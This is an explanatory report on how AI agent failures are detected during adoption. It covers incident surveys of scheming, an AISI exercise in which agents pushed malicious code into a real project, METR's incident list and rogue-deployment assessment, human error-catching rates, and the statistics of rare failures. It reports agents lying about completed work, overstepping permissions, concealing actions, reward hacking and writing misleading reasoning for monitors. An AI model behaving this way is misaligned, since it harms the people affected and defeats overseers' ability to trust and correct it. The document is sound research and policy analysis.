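AI companies use models that nobody else has. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on an unreleased model for coding, multi-step tasks and generating data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

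Outside evaluators also see models early, sometimes with the AI company's safety filters switched off. Software developers, whose field leads most measures of adoption, usually work with released models, but they let agents change files and run programs. A claims handler may get the same model months later and let it do far less.

### What software developers noticed

The largest public collection of such failures comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, and collected only those with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They therefore usually had some record of what the AI system had written, not just a user's description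 of it.

They narrowed the posts down in four steps:

| Step | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI, along with words for scheming or for shock | 3,391,950 |
| Have a cheap language model discard posts that clearly have nothing to do with scheming | 183,420 |
| Have a stronger model score the evidence from 0 to 9, and keep scores of 5 or more | 895 |
| Merge posts about the same event | 698 |

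The cheap model was told to keep anything borderline, so the 183,420 posts are a loose first selection. Fewer than one in 200 scored 5 or more. A 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence of misaligned or covert behavior and that an ordinary error was a less likely explanation. It also meant that the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor or the post's credibility was in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The total includes behavior that was misaligned but not hidden, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the incidents "scheming-related".

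To check the scoring, two people and several language models rated 52 posts. The two people agreed at 0.70, and the best model agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to measure rare mistakes. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to only one harmless post in 500, about 365 of the 895 reports would be false. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by telling the model to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure.

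Some of the failures were noticed because they harmed someone. In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to a widely used software library, and when the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a post attacking him. Shambaugh then wrote about the incident. In another, a user twice asked an agent whether it had saved some files. It said yes both times, but it had saved nothing, and the user lost the data.

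Most of the harm was small or reversible, because the agents worked mainly with code and files that people could restore. Exceptions included a 13-hour outage that a coding tool caused at Amazon's cloud computing business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that the more damaging cases could also have come from agents misunderstanding their instructions.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so growing complaints about AI do not explain the rise. Growing use might, since several new agent products came out during those months, but nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks people gave them. If the 65 incidents came from one million agent tasks and the 319 from 4.9 million, the agents were no more likely to misbehave in March than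 in October.

The count has not risen steadily since then. The Centre continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with government funding. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, about half as many as in the month to March 12, and 306 in July. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers using AI in their work. In one exception, a gym member in Australia had an agent that removed another member from the waiting list for a class and could not put that person back.

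Software developers notice things that the insurer's handlers can't, because the handlers see only a summary. A developer can often follow an agent's steps on the screen, run the code to see whether it works, and compare the files before and after. But the developers' advantage has limits. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case in which a model's written reasoning differed from what drove its answer, and suggest that such cases are hard to spot outside an experiment.

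Relying on posts from X also leaves out most workplaces. A failure appears there only if someone notices it, recognizes that it matters and is free to publish it. Nurses and many professional developers can't share their employer's material. The study therefore provides little evidence about health care, education or government, and its lack of hospital cases is not evidence that hospitals have no failures.

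Still, the method finds failures that other records miss. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories, added 148 entries of all kinds from May through July. The observatory counted 464 scheming-related incidents in June and July alone. The two collections use different criteria, so the ratio means little, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the database included only a small fraction of their incidents.

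### What evaluators noticed

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff traced them to a cybersecurity exercise they had run 122 times with seven models. An agent had gone outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all the records, partly with automated scanning and partly by hand. They found 19 unauthorized actions in ten runs, all directed at real people and organizations.

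Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35. Most of the 19 were part of one agent's continuous effort, so they are not 19 independent failures.

In the most serious case, a human maintainer of the open-source project rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

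Even AISI, a specialist institute, took three days to notice the behavior, which began on July 25. It had no monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran, so the alert came from its general security monitoring. AISI is now adding monitoring of live exercises, restricting internet access and checking past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

The conditions were also far from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the setup led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake. AISI can't say how likely the behavior is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was affecting real people. The incident is strong evidence that a leading model can behave this way without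 being told to. It is much weaker evidence about how an assistant that only summarizes claims would behave.

Evaluators can run the same exercise many times, which gives them an advantage over organizations that use AI for everyday work. They can see whether a behavior recurs, compare models on the same task and read the full record of each run, whereas the insurer's assistant usually handles each claim only once.

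Evaluators can also miss failures, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In October, AISI (2026) published a further analysis of how alignment failures had contributed to the incident, and Anthropic did its own. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in later tests, but the two organizations disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

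METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has put together a wider record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and it gives the origin of each:

| How METR learned of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Cases that companies shared anonymously | 2 |

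More than half of the incidents, 26 of 44, came from developers' own reports, including system cards, in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. Nearly half came from Anthropic, which might mean that its agents misbehave more often, or only that it publishes more about them. No incident came from a bank, a hospital or any other ordinary customer.

In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its permissions and tried to conceal something, but it never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it. This is encouraging for organizations that keep logs, but the list is biased toward failures that leave evidence, because an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear on it. METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much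 more severe incidents.

The list is also a poor guide to how often failures occur. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating and included only the most interesting. It was looking for a range of behavior, and it left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

### What AI companies' own staff noticed

AI companies can watch their agents more closely than any customer can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very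 hard to shut down. METR expected shutting one down to become substantially harder within months, so the second conclusion may already be out of date.

Even METR, the best-placed outsider, saw only what the companies were willing to show. It discloses that they took part voluntarily, could have withdrawn without public notice, and could redact private information. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

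Staff may know more. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

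The sources gave two main reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding success on tasks, and more capable models get better at earning the reward in ways nobody wanted, including by bypassing safeguards. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people and programs monitoring them. If so, the companies are losing some of the insight into their models that their customers lack.

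Most of this evidence comes from anonymous accounts of models that nobody outside the companies can examine. Mills does not say what share of employees "many" represents, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But some employees have spoken under their own names. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In the replies Mills quotes, neither company called the fears unfounded. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

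Anthropic's reply also shows a gap in the buffer view. A company that withholds a model from customers looks cautious to outsiders, even if its own engineers already use the model in production.

### Can early users warn everyone else?

If serious failures appear first among early users, those users could act as a warning system. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare small incidents to near misses in aviation, which reveal a weakness before it causes a crash. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organization, has tried to make such warnings more systematic. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels, starting at 0. At Level 1, signs that people are losing control of AI systems appear only in research or controlled tests. At Level 2, there are isolated incidents in production, or several research findings point to the same problem. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen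 Is Happening* places the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. They included the one at AISI and another, reported in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Early warnings have already changed what some organizations do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra out of concern that hackers could use it. OpenAI has since released the model. Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models and said it had stopped testing them on cybersecurity problems. The halt made another breach less likely, but it also removed one of the ways the company had been finding such failures.

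News of these failures has reached slower adopters too. METR's president described industry-wide patterns to a Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). In Britain, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarized the findings on scheming for public and private organizations. A claims director who read such a summary would learn that agents sometimes ignore instructions, but not whether the insurer's own assistant skips documents.

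Whether a warning carries over depends mainly on what caused the failure. A failure caused by a tendency of the model can appear wherever that model is used, so an insurer could reasonably check its assistant for the false reports of complete reviews that Smyth and colleagues found. Failures with local causes don't carry over this way. Software development elsewhere would not have exposed the flawed input in Epic's sepsis tool. An assistant at a benefits office might likewise fail on an old handwritten form that no software company has used.

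Harm may also be worse in sectors that adopt AI more slowly. A software developer can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but a hospital can't undo a wrong dose. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same tendencies to do more damage as agents gain access to more important systems, so incidents that are mostly harmless among developers may not be in hospitals. Evidence from one setting can also overstate the risk in another. AISI's agents had open internet access and no filters, so a hospital whose tool can only read a patient's file has little reason to expect the same behavior.

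A warning also has to arrive in time. An organization a year behind the leaders should have a year to prepare, unless its supplier updates the model during the pilot or its employees already use the newest chatbots without approval.

The record of incidents alone can't show that failures occur first among early users, because those users also look hardest for failures and publish the most about them. AISI had a security team, full logs and a duty to investigate. A town council running an older model may have none of these, so its failures could have begun earlier without anyone noticing.

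Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving hospitals and public offices the kind of monitoring that evaluators use, then checking whether each fault they find had already been reported. If developers, evaluators or AI companies had already described most of the faults, slower adopters could rely heavily on those warnings. If most were new, a hospital would need its own people to look for faults, however closely the AI companies watched their models.

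## How much use it takes to reveal a failure

However closely people watch an AI system, they can't notice a failure that hasn't happened yet, and a rare failure may need a great many tasks before it happens once. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each task, and each task is independent of the others. All of n tasks then go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one failure in n tasks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

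Suppose a law firm tries an AI research tool with 20 lawyers, who each use it five times a day for 20 working days, for a total of 2,000 tasks. If the tool invents a precedent once in 10,000 tasks on average, the chance that it does so during the trial is only 18%. More than four in five firms running this trial would see no invented precedent, and their partners could truthfully report a perfect record.

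A failure that affects one in 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 tasks. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tasks. Reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch three in ten, it takes about 100,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| Tasks | Chance that the failure occurs | Chance that someone catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18% | 6% |
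| 10,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 59% |
| 100,000 | Over 99% | 95% |

The insurer's 50 handlers settle 1,000 claims a day, which adds up to 30,000 in six weeks and 100,000 in about five months. A year-long pilot is therefore long enough to reveal a fault that does harm once in 10,000 claims. If no one reports the fault during that year, it is probably rarer than that, or handlers are missing it or correcting it without reporting it. Even if handlers caught and reported only three cases in ten, a fault that did occur at that rate would have a less than 0.2% chance of going unreported for a year.

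Rarer faults take much more use to find. Suppose the assistant sends a claimant's medical file to the wrong address once in a million claims. The pilot has a 20% chance of revealing this fault within a year and would need nearly 14 years to have a 95% chance. Full production would reach 95% in about 15 weeks, but it would also send about nine files a year to the wrong address.

### What a clean record rules out

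Organizations usually face the reverse problem, where they don't know the failure rate and want to learn about it from a trial in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tasks without a failure. It comes from the same formula. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the failure rate p at which n tasks in a row would go without a failure only one time in 20, and for large n that rate is close to 3/n.

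For the law firm, the upper bound from the trial is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is one invented precedent in every 667 tasks. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. If the firm then gave the tool to 1,000 lawyers with the same habits, they would use it 1.1 million times a year, and at the upper bound it would produce 1,650 invented precedents a year.

The rule applies only to failures that somebody would have caught. If reviewers catch three in ten, the bound rises to 10/n, which is one in 200 for the law firm. For the insurer, a year of 220,000 claims with no failures caught would put the bound at one in 22,000, which still allows up to 400 harmful cases a year across 8.8 million claims.

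These figures assume that the tasks are alike and the system stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version handles only 55,000 of the insurer's claims, and the bound for the current version is four times as high as the bound for the full year. If the assistant skips documents only in storm claims, and one claim in 100 comes from a storm, only 2,200 of the year's 220,000 claims can reveal the fault, however carefully handlers read the rest.

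### A hundred small pilots

Suppose 100 law firms run the same 2,000-task trial with the same tool. Together they complete 200,000 tasks, and the tool invents about 20 precedents. Roughly 82 firms see none, about 16 see one, and about two see more than one.

A firm that sees one invented precedent can easily blame a badly worded question. To have a 95% chance of seeing two, it would need about 47,000 tasks, more than 20 times as many as in its trial. If reviewers catch three in ten cases, about six of the 100 firms will notice at least one, and probably none will notice two. Together, the firms use the tool more than enough to establish that it invents precedents, but almost no firm does on its own. Whether anyone combines the six reports depends on whom each firm tells.

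### When waiting is enough

In the arithmetic so far, people learn about failures only through use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the opposite, that people learn by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some of the sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. People start with an estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming, and lower it as years pass without one. If they start at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

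The belief falls by the same amount whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. More use therefore adds risk without adding information, which is the paper's reason for favoring gradual adoption. In its numerical example, half of the sectors that have adopted can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years at 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

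Acemoglu and Lensman chose this kind of learning for simplicity, though they argue that people can recognize many misuses of a technology before it spreads widely. That is reasonable for some harms. If a security researcher discovers that outsiders can trick a model into revealing private files, the insurer can read about it. But the insurer can't learn by waiting that its own scanned letters confuse the assistant, because nobody else has those letters. The paper leaves for future work the possibility that early adoption helps people learn, which might justify experiments in a few sectors.

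### When only use will do

In Gans's model of learning by use, a planner acting for society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, from 0 to 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit, but if the technology is harmful, each unit also brings damage larger than the benefit. The planner doesn't know in advance whether the technology is harmful. The chance of finding out during the first period equals the scale of adoption, so a trial at one-tenth of full scale has a 10% chance of exposing a harmful technology.

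Suppose each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 and causes damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. The planner initially believes there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, and gives the second period 0.9 times the weight of the first. The benefit exceeds the expected damage only if the chance of harm is below 25%, so the planner expects to lose 0.2 for each unit of adoption in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2).

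After a first period at scale x with no sign of harm, Bayes's rule gives

new belief = 0.3(1 − x) / [0.3(1 − x) + 0.7]

A clean trial at one-tenth scale lowers the belief to 0.27/0.97, or 0.278. That is still above the break-even point of 0.25, so the planner doesn't expand. The trial cost 0.02 and could not have led to wider use. A trial has to reach 0.22 of full scale before a clean result lowers the belief to 0.25, and about 0.30 before its expected gains cover its cost.

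Full adoption does much better. The planner still expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but then knows for certain whether the technology is harmful. With probability 0.7 it is harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected benefit is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. If it is harmful, the planner stops and loses nothing more. The expected total is 0.63 − 0.2 = 0.43.

| Scale in the first period | Belief in harm if none appears | Expected value |
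|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.278 | −0.02 |
| 0.22 | 0.250 | −0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.146 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 |

In this version of the model, the best choice is always to use the system at full scale or not at all. The insurer's pilot, at one-fortieth of full scale, would lower the belief only from 0.300 to 0.295. This is the strongest formal support for the idea that a small, stalled pilot exposes people to harm without teaching anyone much.

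A pessimistic planner should adopt fully only if its belief in harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where b is the benefit, d is the damage and δ is the weight on the second period. Here that limit is 0.388. The January 2024 draft of the paper gives the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the limit to 0.61, but the plus sign follows from the draft's own payoff equation. At a belief of 0.5, full adoption has a payoff of −0.55 under that equation, so a planner who followed the printed limit would adopt at a loss.

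If adoption is permanent, a planner who adopts fully at a belief of 0.30 still learns the truth after one period but can't act on it, so full adoption is worth −0.38 and never starting is better. At a belief of 0.28, the best plan is to start at about two-fifths of full scale, which is worth slightly more than zero.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

People learn about most real systems partly through use and partly through the passage of time. The insurer can process 2,000 claims in two days, but a claimant who received too little may take six months to discover it and complain. The insurer will see such complaints only if it uses the assistant and then waits long enough for claimants to notice the errors.

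*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that it can't later scale back. The company learns both as it scales and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It also has reason to take too much risk, because other people bear some of the harm or because it would capture an unusually large share of the gains.

The policy they derive is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up, and raises or holds the cap depending on what people have learned so far. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and the company is free to choose any level up to it. If a company that likes risk goes slower than the cap allows, it probably has a good reason, such as private information or the value of waiting for more evidence,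 and its caution benefits everyone else too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better guarantee than the cap in the worst case, across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows it to have. If the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the cap is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The paper leaves open where the cap should be, who should decide that, and how to enforce it.

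The insurer could apply the same idea to itself. It might let 50 handlers use the assistant until it has settled 100,000 claims and six months have passed, then 200 handlers if the results are good. A stalled pilot also has a cap, but nobody has said what evidence would justify raising it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gans's numbers change considerably if people can miss the harm even at full adoption. If an organization using a harmful technology everywhere would notice the harm only three times in ten, the value of full adoption falls from 0.43 to −0.14, because the organization would usually keep using it. With the same benefit and damage, the organization needs about a 47% chance of noticing the harm to break even. An insurer whose handlers rarely report errors therefore can't justify a rapid rollout by saying it will learn from experience.

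In the model, the chance of discovery is also proportional to scale, which poorly describes a fault like the law firm's invented precedents. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of appearing within 30,000 tasks, which for the insurer is about a third of 1% of a year's full production. With this 95% in place of the proportional chance, a tiny pilot is worth about 0.59, more than full adoption, because it reveals almost as much and exposes very few people. If handlers catch three in ten cases of the fault, a pilot of 100,000 claims is worth nearly as much.

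Learning is closer to proportional to use when harms are so rare that a year of full production might show only one. The choice between a small pilot and a fast rollout therefore depends heavily on how common the failure is. A small pilot with attentive reviewers is better than a rush into production when failures are fairly common, but it reveals almost nothing about very rare ones, and wider use is one of the few ways to find them.

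Researchers can also find faults by testing without customers. Gans calls this "lab learning" and assumes that researchers find a harmful fault with some fixed probability, however little people use the technology. With the numbers above, testing first is better than adopting at once if the tests would catch a harmful technology more than about 75% of the time.

Real pilots can also last longer than one period. If the planner repeats the one-tenth trial and sees no harm, the belief falls from 0.300 to 0.278, then 0.258, then 0.238, which is low enough to justify expansion. At the insurer's one-fortieth scale, this would take ten clean periods instead of three. A stall can therefore be useful if somebody is checking and the system doesn't change.

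Damage may not grow in proportion to use, either. If it grew with the square of the scale, a trial at one-tenth scale would cause only a hundredth of the full damage, and its immediate benefits would outweigh that damage. Leaving aside what the planner learns, the best scale would be about two-fifths of full use. An organization would then have good reason to stop partway even if it found no further faults.

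Gans's planner also gets all the benefit of what it learns, whereas a law firm pays for its own trial and every other firm could use the result. Gans makes a similar point about countries, which may do too little of this learning because others benefit from it for free. Each of the 100 firms may therefore sensibly choose a trial too small to reveal much, even though all of them would gain from a larger one.

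### Failures that no small trial shows

All of these calculations assume that the failure can occur during the trial. If the failure needs conditions that the trial lacks, p is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of tasks. A pilot with one AI agent can't show how nine behave together, even if the insurer ran it on another 220,000 claims.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same work. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers made it impossible to meet both, so the agents had to choose between treating enough patients and saving money. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, and discharging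 the rest at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

In the team version, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. All nine agents ran on the same model as the single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

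The researchers had a language model read the agents' records to find out why. Agents in teams each had a part to write, and none was responsible for the whole. They were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Across all the models, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task.

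This failure was not rare, and about 30 runs of each arrangement were enough to measure it. Many pilots complete more runs than that in a day. But an organization that tried the model only as a single agent would not have seen the failure, and a successful team trial on one task might not predict success on the next. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. The other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points, and the three behaviors explained those gaps less well.

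Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements worked best. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on goals they had designed to conflict, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how large it would be in ordinary office work. The result is stronger evidence that tests of one agent can't predict what a team will do.

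The agents in those teams shared a goal, but when a company extends a pilot to every department, its agents may begin to compete. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but drew on the same limited resource. Their 77 scenarios covered shared computing budgets, clinic calendars, group orders or bookings, and queues of software changes waiting for release. In each, they compared a team of separate agents with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests.

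The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In the shared computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the teams achieved 12% and the coordinator 32%. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honored one person's specific request about twice as often as the teams.

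In the computing-budget scenarios, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Still, an organization that had tried only four agents would have seen most of them working and had little reason to expect that most of 16 would do nothing.

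In the clinic, where urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, Opus 5 agents did worse when they could message one another. They succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 81% for agents that couldn't message but could still read shared patient notes. The most effective remedy was instructing agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. These failures may be easy to fix once somebody has seen them, but they appeared only when many agents worked at once.

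Paliskara and colleagues chose situations in which people's requests conflicted, so their results don't show how often teams fail in ordinary use. But the insurer could still create such conflicts by growing. If its assistant became an agent that booked repair inspectors, 50 handlers' agents might always find a free inspector, while 2,000 would compete for the same appointments after every storm.

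Agents can also cause trouble by making the same sensible choice at the same time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents based on OpenAI's GPT a tip about which road to take. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents based on two other families of models shifted in the same direction but did not converge on one road. Someone testing a single agent would have seen it make a reasonable choice but could not have seen the traffic jam.

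Organizations can test many agents together before giving them real work, as all three research teams did. The insurer could test 200 agents on closed claims and a made-up calendar for its inspectors. It would have to guess which conditions matter, and the tests can be expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once, with teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another, processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Paliskara and colleagues think most researchers can't yet afford such experiments.

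## Who is watching during a pilot, and who is told

When a rare failure happens, a person has to recognize it and tell someone who can act on it. In an approved pilot, that person is usually an employee who reads the system's output. Employees outside the pilot may use other AI tools that their managers never see. Even if an employee spots a failure, few rules require anyone to report it.

### How teams supervise approved agents

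The most detailed picture of how organizations supervise AI agents comes from interviews with the people who build them.

 

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with a pilot. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analyzed the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot. Sixty-eight percent of those agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

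Most teams also decide in advance what the agent will do. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a fixed sequence of steps. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatment, looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Another agent, which helps engineers investigate software failures, can read information about the live systems and write a bug report, but it can't alter the systems.

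Teams accept these limits because reliability is their main difficulty. When asked for their top priority in developing agents, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

Frequent checks work well against failures that a reader can see. An engineer who has to approve commands can refuse one that would delete a database, and an agent that can only read files can't delete them. An expert who knows roughly what a claim is worth will question a payment ten times too high.

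Omissions, such as the insurer's skipped documents, are harder to catch. Feedback can also arrive long after the check. Pan and colleagues found that coding agents are a rare case where people can test the result immediately, by running the code. When an AI agent makes a mistake in insurance work, people find out only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

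Some teams save their experts' time by having a second language model grade the output. The interviewed teams that did this sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. This catches errors that the grading model scores low, but a fluent summary that leaves out a document might score well. If the insurer's experts read 5% of high-scoring summaries, they would see only about one of the 22 harmful cases that a one-in-10,000 fault causes in a year, and they might not recognize it.

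The 68% figure comes from 60 answers, and the finding that 74% of teams rely mainly on human evaluation comes from only 31. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks, and a team whose project had stalled had less reason to answer. They also pooled pilots with production systems, so their results can't show whether people read a pilot's output more closely than a production system's.

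Supervision may have loosened since 2025, at least among software developers. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default way to approve actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team subscribers. With this check on, users no longer approve each action themselves.

### How many errors people catch

Several recent experiments have tested human checking by planting errors and counting how many people find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

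Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily recognized that the code was faulty when the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of defect mattered even more than programming skill, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. An organization therefore can't assume that staff who catch one kind of error will catch another.

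Other experiments tested different people and tasks:

| Who checked | What they checked | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 36 people with basic Python skills or better | Hidden defects in an agent's code | 39% |
| Education experts | Planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos | 44% |
| 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among an agent's requests | 14% |
| 27 radiologists | Wrong suggestions about mammograms | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

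The second row comes from *EduPanel* (2026). Experts caught 55% of the errors when the planted rating was four points off, but only 29% when it was two points off. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognized that the AI's rating was wrong. The equivalent at the insurer would be a handler who doubts a summary but leaves the payment unchanged.

The third row comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. Anthropic published the result to support replacing human approval with its automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. But the experiment helps explain why people approve 97% of permission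 requests in ordinary use. Most requests are probably safe, so you can't tell from that rate alone whether people read them.

None of these groups caught half of the errors overall. Wu caught about 70% of the silent failures in a personal assistant, but had also built the system. People probably catch a larger share of all the mistakes they meet in their jobs, because researchers tend to plant errors that look like correct work, since obvious ones would reveal little. But a summary that skips a document also looks like correct work, so three or four cases in ten would be a reasonable starting estimate of what the insurer's handlers would notice.

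### Whether checking weakens as trust grows

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because the drop happened within one session, tiredness or boredom could explain it as well as trust could.

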